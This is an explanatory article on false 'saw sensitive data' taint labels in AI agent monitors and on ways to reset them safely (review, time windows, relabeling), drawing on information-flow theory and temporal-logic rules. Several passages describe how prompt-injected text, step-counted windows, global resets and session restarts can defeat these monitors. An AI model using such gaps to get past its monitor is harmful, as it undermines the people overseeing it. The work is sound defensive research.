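# Clearing false "saw sensitive data" labels in AI agent monitors: declassification, time limits and relabeling

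## What a sticky false sensitivity label is

A sensitivity label is a mark that a security program attaches to data to record how far the data may travel. In programs that guard AI agents, the label usually spreads: once an agent reads data labeled sensitive, the program treats whatever the agent produces next as possibly containing that data and stops it from leaving the organisation. The label is false if the data was harmless, and sticky if nothing later in the run removes it. A sticky false label blocks legitimate work from the time the agent reads the mislabeled data until the run ends.

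### The agent, its trace and the monitor

An AI agent is a language model with tools. According to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), an agent differs from a chatbot because it can act, for example by browsing the web, querying databases, sending messages and editing documents. A typical job starts with a request, such as replying to the first email in an inbox. The system assembles a prompt from the request, its standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model then proposes a tool call, ordinary software executes it, and the agent either returns a result or repeats the process. Because separate software executes the call, the model never accesses a file or mail server directly, and another program can intervene before the call runs.

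A trace is the record of an agent's run. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) represents it as a sequence of steps, each consisting of a tool, its arguments and the result. The agent's context at any step is everything accumulated before it, including the model's own reasoning. The model composes its next action from all of this, so a paragraph it read at step 4 can reappear, reworded, in an email at step 24.

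A monitor is a program outside the agent that checks each tool call against a rule and allows or blocks it. The rule here is "after a sensitive read, no external send". One reason for this rule is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them. But leaks also happen without an attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for developers, describes a user, Alex, who tells an agent to deal with his unanswered mail. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't yet allowed to see the figures, is curious about them. An agent that has read both messages may well put the numbers in its answer to Marco.

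To enforce such a rule, a monitor has to remember earlier steps. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) built *Tether*, a monitor for agents that type commands into a terminal, and they explain it with an example of three commands. The agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the upload again. The two upload commands are identical, but the monitor has to allow the first and deny the second. Tether can do this because it keeps a label for every file and updates the labels at each step.

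The labeler decides what counts as sensitive. In Tether it is a list of file-name patterns with a default for everything else, but it could also be a classifier or a language model that reads the content. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines a labeling function broadly, as any mechanism that maps a conversation history to a set of values. It notes that traditional monitoring assumes the relevant facts are fully observable, while a language model's output may show them only in part. A monitor can therefore apply its rule correctly to labels that are partly guesses.

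### A handbook and a blocked email

Suppose a user asks an AI office assistant at a water utility to put together the quarterly water-quality report, which the utility publishes anyway, and email it to the local newspaper. At step 4 the agent opens `secretary-handbook.txt`, the secretary's office's guide to formatting public reports. The labeler goes by file names, and one of its patterns marks any name containing "secret" as sensitive, so it marks this file because "secretary" contains "secret".

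| Step | Tool call | Label on the data | Taint afterwards | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | open the table of test results | Public | Public | allows |
| 4 | open `secretary-handbook.txt` | Sensitive (false) | Sensitive | allows |
| 5–23 | check figures, write `report.pdf` | Sensitive (false) | Sensitive | allows |
| 24 | email `report.pdf` to the newspaper | Sensitive (false) | Sensitive | blocks |

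Taint, in the fourth column, is the label the agent's context carries because of what the agent has read. Nothing looks wrong at step 4, since the rule permits reading. The problem appears twenty steps later, when its cause is far back in the trace.

### Why taint only rises

Labels form an ordered set. The example has two, with Public below Sensitive; a sample policy in Tether has four, running from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. When data from two sources mixes, the result takes the *join* of their labels, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that is at least as strict as both. On a simple ladder the join is just the stricter of the two:

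Public ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive

Labels can also be lists of permitted readers, and then the join keeps only the people on every list. Microsoft applies this to the mail example, where Priya's message is labeled {Alex, Priya} and Marco's is labeled {Alex, Marco}. Only Alex may read an answer that draws on both, so the agent may not send it to Marco automatically. If Priya had copied Marco, the answer's label would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent it.

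Write T for the taint and ℓ for the label of whatever the agent reads next. The update at each read is

T ← T ⊔ ℓ

A join is never lower than either of its parts, so each read either raises the taint or leaves it unchanged. After any number of reads, the taint is the join of all their labels. With only two levels, it stays Public only if every label was Public, so one false sensitive label raises it even if a hundred other reads were correctly labeled Public.

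The mistake also spreads to files. When the agent writes to a file, Tether joins the context's taint into the file's label, because the text may derive from anything in the context. In the water utility's run, `report.pdf` itself becomes Sensitive. Tether's sample upload rule checks the join of the context's taint and the file's own label, so a repair that cleared only the context would leave the email blocked.

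None of Tether's eleven kinds of action lowers the taint of the context. Deleting a file clears only that file's label. Sistla and colleagues left out the standard operations for releasing data because their policy didn't need them, and they say these would be easy to add. The join makes labels sticky by default, so designers have to add a reset deliberately.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give a model's response the joined label of everything in its context because, they argue, nobody can follow a label precisely through a language model. They concede that this may be overly conservative and point to methods that work out which messages actually influenced a response. *Ghost in the Agent* passes taint on only where the old content causally contributed to the new, and gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1. Neither refinement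 would help with the water report, because the handbook did shape its layout, so the label spread correctly even though it was false.

The taint on an agent's context can also be false, for practical purposes, even when the files' labels are right. An agent that searches a whole disk for a word opens every file on it, including secret ones, whether or not anything from them reaches its context. Tether observes only the operating system's record of opened files, so it counts them all as read and blocks the agent's later actions. Since real attacks are rare, Sistla and colleagues expect most blocks in deployment to fall on benign actions.

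### The high-water mark of 1969

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, places these defenses in the tradition of classical information-flow control and cites Denning's work from 1976. The rising label is older. In 1969, Weissman's *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* described an IBM mainframe that several people with different clearances could use at once, with files at four levels: Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. For each job, the system recorded the highest level of any file the job had opened so far. Weissman called this the high-water mark, after the ring that shows how high the water stood in a bathtub. Any new file took that level as its classification.

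The scheme was a response to a disagreement that continues today. Operations staff feared that automatic classification would produce too many overclassified files, while security officers feared too many underclassified ones. The mark mainly addressed the officers' concern. By Weissman's own account, it rarely underclassifies but tends to overclassify files that a job creates late, as a report finished at step 23 would be. The owner of a file could correct its access information manually with a command, and the system printed the current mark on the user's terminal every hundred lines or so as a reminder.

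In ADEPT-50 only new files took the mark. Under a stricter variant existing files rise as well whenever a job opens them, and this variant is the source of a well-known illustration. Someone writing a Confidential document looks up a word in an unclassified dictionary, and the dictionary becomes Confidential. The author of a Secret report checks a spelling and makes it Secret. Then the person assembling the daily intelligence briefing consults it, and the office dictionary is Top Secret, although no secret has ever entered it. (In ADEPT-50 as built, the dictionary would have kept its label.)

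Landwehr, who surveyed formal security models for the US Naval Research Laboratory in 1981, attributed the overclassification to a mark that can never decrease during a run. He also found that ADEPT-50 labeled new files but did not stop a malicious program from copying classified data into an existing unclassified file. The Bell–LaPadula model of the early 1970s prevented this by banning "write down", meaning any transfer from a higher level to a lower one. The agent rule combines a taint that only rises with a ban on sending anything to a level below it. ADEPT-50's overclassification mostly inconvenienced whoever needed the file next, but in an agent monitor the same error stops the job.

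### What the rule is trying to guarantee

The ideal behind such rules is *noninterference*: what an outsider can observe must be the same whatever the secrets are. If out(p, m) stands for the public output of a system given public input p and secret m, the requirement is

out(p, m) = out(p, n) for every p and all secrets m and n.

If the handbook were secret, the email would satisfy noninterference as long as the agent would have sent the same report at the same point whatever the handbook contained. Checking this requires comparing runs, but a monitor has only one run to check. Sistla and colleagues list among their method's limits that a monitor of single traces cannot precisely guarantee a property that concerns sets of traces. It can, however, forbid every action that might break the property. Costa and colleagues say that enforcing noninterference on an agent would essentially mean disallowing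 any tool that may write to a public place after any tool that may have read a secret. The theory therefore leads to the rule "after a sensitive read, no external send". They judge this rule too restrictive and settle for explicit secrecy, a weaker guarantee that stops direct flows of data but lets an observer infer a little from the order of the agent's tool calls. Temporal logic can be used to write a reset into such a rule.

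### Correction, declassification and endorsement

Even with perfect labels, noninterference would rule out a good deal of ordinary computing. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give the example of publishing the average salary from a confidential database. A password check is another example, since a failed login reveals that the guess was wrong. Sabelfeld and Sands use *declassification* to mean the deliberate release of sensitive information in cases like these, where the data is correctly labeled as secret and someone with the authority to release part of it accepts that disclosure.

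Clearing the label on the handbook is a *correction* that releases nothing sensitive, because the newspaper learns only what the utility was always willing to tell it.

The monitor can't distinguish a false label from a correct one. If the agent reads `secretary-pay.txt`, a real salary list, instead of the handbook, the same pattern matches, the taint rises to the same level, and the monitor blocks the same email at step 24. Resetting the taint from Sensitive to Public is also the same operation in both runs. So no rule that relies on the label alone can clear it for the handbook but keep it for the salary list. Telling the files apart requires information beyond the label, such as the file's text or the judgment of a person who knows what the file is for, and that source can also be wrong.

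Every reset is therefore a bet. Let p be the probability that the label is true, L the cost of a leak and B the cost of a blocked task. Clearing the label is the better choice when

p × L < (1 − p) × B

If a leak is 99 times as bad as a blocked task, p has to be under one percent. The formula somewhat overstates the risk, because a true label does not mean that this particular message carries the secret. An agent that has read the salary list may still send a water report that contains nothing from it. But the formula understates the risk in another way, because it assumes that the person or program deciding will estimate p with equal care each time. False labels make true ones less safe because, as Landwehr warned, routine overclassification is likely to lead to routine downgrading, which makes errors and deliberate violations harder to detect.

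*Endorsement* is the counterpart of declassification for trust. Data can carry an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, alongside its sensitivity label. Here too the stricter label applies to a mix, so data combined with anything untrusted becomes untrusted. Endorsing data means treating it as trusted although it came from an untrusted source. This lets the source influence the agent, for instance through instructions that a stranger planted in a web page, but it reveals no secret. Endorsement can also affect declassification, because, as Sabelfeld and Sands note, endorsed data may then be used in decisions about what to declassify. In one policy that Microsoft describes, an agent may not post publicly if its context is both private and untrusted, so clearing either label lifts the block.

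There are three remedies for a label that may be false: human review, a time or scope limit, and relabeling. In human review, a person looks at the file or message and either allows the blocked call or upholds the block. A time limit makes the label expire after a set number of steps or hours, whether or not the label is true. A scope limit permits the release of only specified data to a specified recipient within a specified period. In relabeling, a second labeler, usually a stronger model, decides whether the label is correct. Shim and colleagues use a related check at the point of release, in which a model isolated from the agent's conversation compares the protected records with the outgoing message.

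## Formal theory: the conditions a safe release must meet

Any reset weakens noninterference, the requirement that secrets make no difference to what an outsider can observe. A designer who adds a reset needs to know what guarantee is left. Sabelfeld and Sands reviewed the guarantees that researchers in programming-language security had proposed, and sorted them by whether they restrict what information a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, or when.

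### What, who, where and when

A *what* policy limits the content that can be released. It might let a program publish the average of some salaries, or write four digits of a card number in a log. A *who* policy specifies whose authority a release needs. In one scheme, the label on a piece of data records its owner, and only code running with the owner's authority can lower the label. A *where* policy confines releases to certain places, such as one trusted component that all outgoing data must pass through. A *when* policy makes a release depend on time or on an earlier event. For example, a program might hand over a software key only after the buyer's payment has arrived.

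Sabelfeld and Sands use a credit card to show what happens when a policy limits what is released but not who chooses it. The policy lets a shop log at most four digits of the card number at each purchase. Someone who can choose different digits each time has the full sixteen-digit number after four purchases, even though every log entry obeyed the policy. Always logging the last four digits would prevent this, because nobody could then choose which digits to log.

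The remedies for a false label have similar gaps. Human review mainly establishes who decides. A reviewer at the water utility who answers "yes, send the report" may not have decided which version of `report.pdf` may go, to which addresses, or whether the answer still holds tomorrow. A time window sets when a label stops applying, but after that the agent can send whatever it still holds to anyone. Relabeling determines what may be released, since the second model judges whether this particular content is sensitive. It doesn't control who can influence that judgment, so a stranger whose text is in the file has some influence over it.

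None of these remedies specifies where in the system data may be released. The usual formal treatment, *intransitive noninterference*, adds a declassifier level between secret and public, and data may flow from secret to public only through it. In an agent monitor, this means that only one component can lower labels and that every outgoing call passes through it. A scoped release covers several of the dimensions at once. Sabelfeld and Sands compare this aim to perimeter defence in network security, where the weakest point determines how safe the whole is. For the same reason, Askarov and Sabelfeld's *Localized Delimited Release* combines a policy on what may be released with one on where.

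### Four principles, applied to resets

Sabelfeld and Sands also propose four principles as sanity checks on any definition of secure release. They wrote the principles for programs, so applying them to a monitor takes some adapting. They don't think every policy must satisfy all four, but a failure is a reason to examine closely why the designer can accept it.

*Semantic consistency* means that replacing a part of a program that declassifies nothing with an equivalent part must not change whether the program counts as secure. For a monitor, two runs that do the same work in different ways should get the same verdict. The labeler in the water utility's run fails this condition because renaming the handbook to `office-handbook.txt` would change the verdict but not the content. A window counted in steps also fails, because the same job may run past a twenty-step window when done as thirty small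 commands but finish well within it as one script. Tying the expiry to an event, such as the removal of the data, avoids this. Human reviewers and second models can also fail by judging two wordings of the same content differently.

Under *conservativity*, a program with no declassification must satisfy plain noninterference. Human review and relabeling fit this well enough, since the monitor applies its full rule until someone clears a label. A time window fits badly because it lets data out in runs where nobody decided to release anything. The designer can fix this by treating and logging each expiry as a declassification.

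*Monotonicity of release* is the principle that adding a declassification to a secure program cannot make it insecure. It fails when a policy refers to the releases themselves. Suppose a message is encrypted with a one-time pad, so that the pad and the encrypted text reveal the message only when combined. A sensible policy allows the release of either one, provided the other stays secret. A program that releases the pad and also contains a declassification of the encrypted text violates this policy, even if that declassification reveals nothing. Deleting the declassification makes the program secure again. A quota on resets can cause the same problem. If the utility allows one release per run and a reviewer uses it on the handbook, the monitor will later block a release that a manager has properly approved. Counting corrections separately from declassifications would prevent this, but the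 reviewer would then have to say which of the two she is making.

*Non-occlusion*, the requirement that a declassification never hide another leak, matters most for resets. Sabelfeld and Sands illustrate it with a deliberately naive policy under which a program is secure if any two runs look the same to the public, or if one of them executes a declassification. This policy satisfies the other three principles, yet a single declassification permits any other leak. A reset that sets the whole context's taint back to Public has the same flaw. Suppose the agent opens the handbook at step 4 and the real salary list, `secretary-pay.txt`, at step 9. If a reviewer looks at the handbook, sees that it is harmless and clears the taint, the reset also clears the salaries.

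To avoid this, the monitor has to change the handbook's label to Public and join the labels of all the reads again. The result stays Sensitive because of the salary list. A monitor that stores only the current taint cannot recompute the result, because a join has no inverse: Sensitive ⊔ Sensitive and Public ⊔ Sensitive are both Sensitive. The monitor therefore has to record provenance, meaning which sources went into the context and into each file. Time windows also require tracking each source separately. If all reads share one clock, then when the handbook's label expires at step 24, the monitor also clears the label of a salary list that the agent opened at step 23.

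Sabelfeld and Sands add a special case, the *trailing attack*, in which a program leaks data after its last planned declassification. When they extended one published policy to all programs, it checked a run only up to that point and so missed the leak. An approval that switches the monitor off for the rest of the run has the same defect. The remedy is to let the monitor raise the taint again at the next sensitive read.

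### Delimited release

For the question of what a program releases, Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, give an exact condition. The programmer marks the expressions e₁, …, eₙ whose values the program may reveal. Let M₁ and M₂ be two starting states, each a list of the values of all variables, and let =ₗ mean that two states agree on every public variable. With only two levels, a program c satisfies *delimited release* if, for all M₁ and M₂,

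M₁ =ₗ M₂ and eᵢ(M₁) = eᵢ(M₂) for every i ⟹ c(M₁) =ₗ c(M₂)

If two starting states differ only in their secrets, and every marked expression has the same value in both, the public results must also be the same whenever both runs finish. With no marked expressions, this condition is ordinary noninterference.

For example, if two employees earn 2 and 3 thousand, the marked expression is their average salary, (h₁ + h₂)/2. The second starting state swaps the two salaries, which does not change the average. The intended program publishes this average. An altered program first copies employee 1's salary over employee 2's and then publishes the average of the two copies.

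| Starting state | h₁ | h₂ | Average at the start | Honest program publishes | Altered program publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| M₂ | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The marked expression is 2.5 in both states, so the published figures must match. The original program passes. The altered program fails because it publishes employee 1's salary, which is 2 in one state and 3 in the other. Both programs have the same release statement, so checking that statement alone would miss the problem. The definition does not test whether the policy is wise. With only two employees, either can work out the other's pay from the average.

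In the false-label case, the marked expression is the full text of the handbook. Two starting states with the same handbook but different salary lists must then lead to the same email. The email may depend on any part of the handbook but not on the salary list, which is presumably what a reviewer who clears the handbook intends.

To enforce delimited release, Sabelfeld and Myers forbid a program from changing any variable used in a declassification before the declassification happens. The equivalent rule in a monitor is that an approval covers the contents the reviewer saw and lapses if the agent later edits the file. Their check is stricter than the definition requires, because it also rejects a program that replaces a secret number with its parity (odd or even) and then releases the result, although the parity reveals less than the number. A monitor built this way would block an agent that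 had only shortened an approved report.

Repeated releases can also leak more than intended. A shopping program may need to reveal, with a single yes or no, whether a customer's electronic wallet holds enough for a purchase. Sabelfeld and Myers show that a program can extract an n-bit balance in n answers by repeating the question with different prices and subtracting from the balance as it goes. Delimited release rules this program out. In a monitor, limiting how many times a release can be used limits the same kind of leak, because k yes-or-no answers carry at most k bits.

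### Robust declassification

Delimited release does not restrict who can cause a release. Zdancewic and Myers addressed this in 2001, and Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic turned their idea into a property that a compiler can check in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*. A passive attacker only watches the public results, while an active attacker can also change untrusted data and code. Declassification is *robust* if the active attacker learns no more about the secrets than the passive one. Once designers have established robustness, they can check that the releases are as intended when no attacker interferes, instead of reasoning about every possible attack.

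Their first example is a program that publishes a secret z if a variable x is true. An attacker who can set x decides whether the program releases anything, and one who can copy a different secret into z decides what it releases. The declassification is robust only if the attacker can do neither.

The formal definition compares four runs. Let c[a] be the program with the attacker's code a in the places open to untrusted code, and let ≈ mean that the attacker sees no difference. Then for all starting states M₁ and M₂ and all attacks a and a′,

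c[a](M₁) ≈ c[a](M₂) ⟹ c[a′](M₁) ≈ c[a′](M₂)

A program is robust if, leaving aside runs that never finish, any two secrets that look alike under one attack also look alike under every other. Myers and colleagues enforce this with a typing rule. A program may declassify only trusted data, and untrusted data must not influence whether the program reaches the point of declassification. They prove that every program that obeys the rule is robust.

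This condition is hard for an agent to meet. Web pages and emails from outside are untrusted, and so is anything the agent writes after reading them. None of this text may determine whether the monitor clears a label or what the agent sends out afterward.

Human review fails the test if the reviewer relies on the agent's own account of why the block is a mistake, since a stranger's text may have shaped that account. She needs to open the handbook herself, from where the utility keeps it, and see the actual email. With relabeling, the monitor has to fetch the file and ask the second model itself, because an agent that supplies an excerpt chooses what the model judges. The model still reads the file's own text, which is acceptable for a handbook written by the utility's staff but much less so for an email from outside. If a time window is counted in steps, untrusted text can influence when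 the label expires by including instructions that make the run longer. Measuring the window in clock time removes that influence, but the agent still chooses what to send after the label expires.

Taken literally, the typing rule would also block the water report if the agent had consulted a single outside web page while writing it, because the report would then be untrusted data. Myers and colleagues accept that full robustness is too restrictive for many real systems, so they relax it to *qualified robustness*. This lets a program endorse particular untrusted data, and the definition then treats the endorsed value as if it could have been anything. A reviewer who reads the agent's final draft and vouches for it makes such an endorsement. However, Sabelfeld and Sands found that qualified robustness violates non-occlusion, so an endorsement in one place can make a real leak elsewhere count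 as permitted. In *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011), Askarov and Myers still described defining what security remains once programs use these mechanisms as a continuing challenge.

### Erasure

A time window rests on the assumption that old data stops mattering, and the theory of erasure makes that assumption precise. Chong and Myers (2005), in *Language-Based Information Erasure*, introduced policies under which a program must erase information or make it less accessible. Hunt and Sands, in *Just Forget It*, write the simplest form as

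a ᶜ↗ b

Data under this policy starts at level a and rises to the stricter level b as soon as condition c holds. For example, a payment system may use a card number during a transaction but must keep no record of it afterwards.

Erasure therefore tightens the restrictions on data as time passes, while a time window loosens them. The window is defensible if the data is gone by the time the label is, but overwriting the original value may not be enough to achieve this. In an example from Hunt and Sands, a server reads a card number, computes a payment record from it, sends the record to the bank and then overwrites the number with zero. The payment record still contains the number. More subtly, if a program adds one to a counter when the card is a Visa and then zeroes the number, the counter retains a little information about it. Their definition rules out both cases by requiring that, after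 the erasure, the program's state look the same whatever the number was, to every observer except those at level b or above.

By this standard, dropping the text of a file from an agent's context after ten steps erases nothing if a summary, plan or draft based on it remains. Hunt and Sands also prove that a program that already satisfies noninterference erases x to level b exactly when it would still satisfy noninterference with x at level b from the start. To let a true label expire safely, one therefore has to show that nothing still accessible at lower levels depends on the data, and the passage of time does not help show this.

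Enforcement needs both analysis and deletion. *End-to-end enforcement of erasure and declassification* (2008) combines a type system with a simple mechanism that overwrites data while the program runs. In *Cryptographic Enforcement of Language-Based Information Erasure*, Askarov, Moore and colleagues name two practical obstacles: correctly identifying which data to erase, and reliably deleting a possibly large volume of it from storage that isn't fully trustworthy. For an agent, the first obstacle is worse because a monitor can't detect which of the model's notes derive from the file.

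### Trust labels in the LLMbda calculus

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, built several of these ideas into LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value, and the conversation with the model, carries a label that can contain U (untrusted), S (secret), both or neither. Garby and colleagues proved their theorems in Lean, a system for machine-checked proofs. The theorems are about the same interpreter that calls the model.

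Two of the language's operations limit what a conversation picks up. The `fork` operation runs part of the work on a temporary copy of the conversation and then returns to the original. The `clear` operation empties the conversation and lowers its label to that of the decisions that led the program to this point. This reset resembles erasure, and it is sound because the messages disappear along with their label. Values that the program computed earlier keep their labels. The water utility's agent could start a fresh task after clearing its conversation, but its draft report would still be Sensitive.

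A third operation, `endorse`, changes trust labels. Write pc for the label of the decisions that led the program to the endorsement. The result then gets the label

pc ⊔ ⟨trust part of the requested label, secrecy part of the old label⟩

If untrusted data influenced those decisions, pc contains U, and the join puts U back on the result, so the value stays untrusted. The secrecy part of the result comes from the old label, so endorsement can't lower confidentiality. If a program endorses a secret password as entirely clean, the result is still secret. The main theorem about `endorse` is that secrets stay out of public outputs, whatever untrusted inputs an attacker supplies and however the program endorses them.

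The protection can fail on the trust side if an earlier endorsement wrongly removed the U. Code built from that data then runs as trusted, and its own endorsements take effect. Garby and colleagues offer a variant that marks each endorsed value and does not endorse it again. Another variant endorses only values from a fixed list, so an attacker who controls the choice among eight categories gets log₂ 8 = 3 bits of influence. Garby and colleagues have not yet proved a formal bound for this second variant.

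Since `endorse` does not change the secrecy label, it would not unblock the water report. Garby and colleagues point out that their construction also works with the secrecy and trust parts of the label swapped, which turns endorsement into declassification. The theorem then guarantees that clearing a secrecy label cannot make untrusted data pass as trusted. It gives no assurance about the secrets that the program clears, which a mistaken correction could expose.

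They also measured how much endorsement helps agents complete tasks, using sixteen banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with three attempts at each. An agent running on Qwen3.7-plus completed 36 of 48 attempts with endorsement and 30 without it. On MiMo-v2.5 the figures were 31 and 26. The margins of error are around twenty percentage points, so these totals alone are weak evidence, but the mechanism behind the gap is clear. Three of the tasks require the agent to read an untrusted file and act on it, for instance by paying a bill, which the rules forbid without endorsement.

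Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs under attack across three models. Both runs involved the same attack on the same task. The agent had to follow payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Disabling endorsement blocks this attack but also blocks the legitimate payment. Garby and colleagues argue that the authority to trust the file really comes from the user's request to follow its payment instructions, and that the endorsement only records that request.

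### What the theorems take for granted

Delimited release requires someone to write down in advance the expression whose value may be released. This is easy for an average salary but impossible for "a summary of the handbook that gives away nothing else", because a language model's summary is not a formula that anyone can inspect. Garby and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming nothing about what the model does with its input and giving its response the label of the whole conversation. Their proof therefore covers any model, but their method keeps the coarse taint that makes false labels so disruptive.

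Robust declassification assumes a program with a clear boundary between trusted code and the places where an attacker can interfere. An agent's context has no such boundary, since instructions and data arrive as one stream of text. The theorem also assumes that whatever decides on the release is trusted. A human reviewer may meet that condition, but a second model that reads the disputed file is exposed to the text whose influence the theorem excludes, and nobody has proved that the model will ignore instructions in it. The theorem behind FlowSeal, a recent defence for agents, similarly holds only if its checker makes no errors.

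Most of these definitions also overlook the information revealed when a monitor blocks a run. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of single runs. If every run finishes, those probabilities must be the same whatever the secret is. If the monitor halts some runs, the probabilities of public outcomes may differ between two secrets by up to the average of their halting rates. For example, if 10% of runs are halted under one secret and 20% under the other, the difference may be up to 15 percentage points. One such signal is usually tolerable, but an agent that may retry receives a new one with each attempt. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL, a defence that separates planning from reading untrusted data, had this weakness because its retry loop ran outside its monitor. They avoided it in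 their agent by having the model practise on artificial data first, so that the real run needs no retries. A reviewer or second model that answers the agent directly with "cleared" or "denied" sends the same kind of signal, so the monitor has to count or withhold those answers.

All of these theorems start from labels that someone else has supplied. Garby and colleagues note that the developer of the tools must label the sources correctly. The theory has no concept of a false label, so correcting one amounts to restarting the proof with different labels. If the correction is right, full noninterference can hold without an exception for the handbook. But if the reviewer is wrong and the file was secret, its contents can leak without violating any of the theorems, which still hold for the new labels.

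## Formal theory: how a reset is written into a monitor's rule

If a reviewer discovers in the middle of a run that a label was false, the monitor has to determine at the next outgoing call which of the agent's earlier reads still count, because it can't restart the run with a better label. Temporal logic is a notation for conditions like this, which depend on the order and timing of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) traces it to the tense logic that Arthur Prior introduced around 1960. Computer scientists use it to write rules that a program can check against a log.

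### "Once" and "since"

The rules here need only two operators about the past. "Once φ" is true at a step if φ is true then or was true at any earlier step. "φ since ψ" is true if ψ happened at some point and φ has held at every step after it, as in "the door has stayed shut since the alarm rang". Let *sread* mean that the agent opens data labeled sensitive, and *send* that it sends something outside. With ¬ for "not" and → for "implies", the sticky rule is

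always (send → ¬ once sread)

In the water utility's run, "once sread" becomes true at step 4, when the agent opens the handbook. No later event can make it false, so the monitor blocks the email at step 24.

The word "always" also means that one blocked email can make the whole formula false for the rest of the run, because the log still records the attempt that broke the condition. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, describes a monitor that enters a violation state after such an attempt and never leaves it. If the policy is to block on every violation, the monitor then rejects later requests that are valid. Checking only the part inside the parentheses, afresh at each send, lets the agent try again after a reviewer has cleared the handbook. Restarting the monitor after every rejection would also end the violation state, but Ferrando warns that this can erase approvals,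 revocations and other history that safety still depends on.

### Three repairs on one run

Suppose the agent opens the handbook at step 4 and the real salary list, `secretary-pay.txt`, at step 9. A reviewer clears the handbook at step 20, and the agent tries to email the report at step 24. The monitor should block the email because of the salary list. If the agent had never opened that list, the monitor should allow it. (The labels on files, such as the report's own, come in later.)

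A *global reset* stops counting every sensitive read that came before it:

always (send → ¬(¬reset since sread))

A *time window* counts a sensitive read only if it lies within the last w steps or minutes:

always (send → ¬ once≤w sread)

*Per-source clearing* counts a sensitive read until someone clears that particular source d. The symbol ∃ means "there is some":

always (send → ¬ ∃d (once sread(d) ∧ ¬ once cleared(d)))

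The table shows what a monitor has to remember under each rule, with a window of 14 steps.

| Step | Event | Global reset: stored bit | Time window: steps since last sensitive read | Per-source clearing: uncleared sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | agent opens handbook | 1 | 0 | handbook |
| 9 | agent opens salary list | 1 | 0 | handbook, salary list |
| 20 | reviewer clears handbook | 0 | 11 | salary list |
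| 24 | agent emails report | 0: allows | 15: allows | salary list: blocks |

Without step 9, all three rules would allow the email, which is correct. With it, only per-source clearing gives the right answer.

### A global reset needs one bit

A monitor doesn't have to search the log to evaluate "since". The statement "φ since ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and the whole statement was true one step ago. For the global reset, this gives an update for a single stored bit b:

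b ← sread or (b and not reset)

The monitor blocks a send when b is 1. The sticky rule also needs one bit, so adding a global reset takes no extra memory. But the bit doesn't record which read set it, so when the reviewer clears the handbook at step 20, she also erases the record of the salary list. If she had cleared the handbook at step 6, reading the salary list at step 9 would have set the bit again and the email would have stayed blocked. The outcome depends on when she acts, even though she is judging only the handbook.

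Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a condition under which a global reset is safe, with proofs checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The agents in this work follow a plan fixed before they read anything untrusted, and the danger is that a model obeys instructions hidden in what it reads. Taint therefore means that the context holds untrusted text, but the rule has the same form: after an untrusted read, the monitor withdraws every tool that a hidden instruction could call. If it never gives those tools back, then injections that make a single call reveal nothing about the user's data that the plan couldn't have revealed without them. The main proof covers attackers who see the content and order of messages but not their timing. It relies on a condition that must hold at every step:

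context is tainted → monitor denies the withdrawn tools

A reset breaks this condition if it returns the tools while the text is still in the context. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent handles a series of reports, and the user's next report restores its ability to send while an earlier email is still in the context, where the model could obey it. The safe version restores the tools only in a fresh session, which has to clear everything the model retains from untrusted content, including any memory that a retrieval system carries over.

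The same condition is useful for sensitivity labels. A reset preserves it either by removing the data from the context or by showing that the data was never sensitive. A reviewer who corrects a label does the second, but only for the sources she has looked at.

Starting a new session can also reset the monitor unintentionally. Dogwood, an open-source rule language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has operators for checking an agent's recorded actions. In the hosted service described in AWS's *Temporal policies*, the caller supplies the session identifier, and each session starts with an empty history. Adding or updating a temporal policy also ends the sessions in progress. If the agent carries its old context into the next session, the model can still use data from reads that are no longer in the monitor's history. A designer can prevent this by having the component that clears the context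 also issue the session identifiers.

### A time window depends on the order of the reads

To apply a time window, the monitor stores either the number of steps since the latest sensitive read or the clock time of that read. One number is enough, because if the latest sensitive read is too old to count, so are all the earlier ones.

In the example, a window of 15 to 19 steps would have worked. The salary list is 15 steps old when the agent sends the email, so it would still count. In a run with only the handbook, that read would be 20 steps old and would no longer count. If the agent read the files in the opposite order, with the salary list at step 4 and the handbook at step 9, the monitor would need a window of at least 20 steps to block the email because of the salary list, but one shorter than 15 steps to allow it in a run with only the handbook. No single length does both, because the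 age of a read does not indicate whether its label is true.

The count also depends on which events reach the monitor. Ferrando points out that a limit of six observations means six after filtering, so dropping routine diagnostic events can make an old approval look recent. With a sensitive read, the same filtering makes the monitor more cautious, because a read that looks recent keeps the block in place longer. Logging more kinds of events shortens the window. A designer who changes what the monitor logs therefore has to recheck the window or measure it in clock time.

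Time limits are much safer on a permission than on sensitive reads, because the monitor blocks when a permission expires but allows when the window on sensitive reads runs out. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote a rule that lets an agent export data only if someone consented within the past 24 hours. They checked it with MonPoly, an existing monitor for *metric first-order temporal logic*, which adds time limits and variables such as d to the operators above. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent, flagged one after 48 hours, and accepted one made 10 hours after consent was renewed. Changing "once cleared(d)" to "once≤t cleared(d)" in the per-source rule adds the same kind of limit, so each clearance expires after time t and the block returns.

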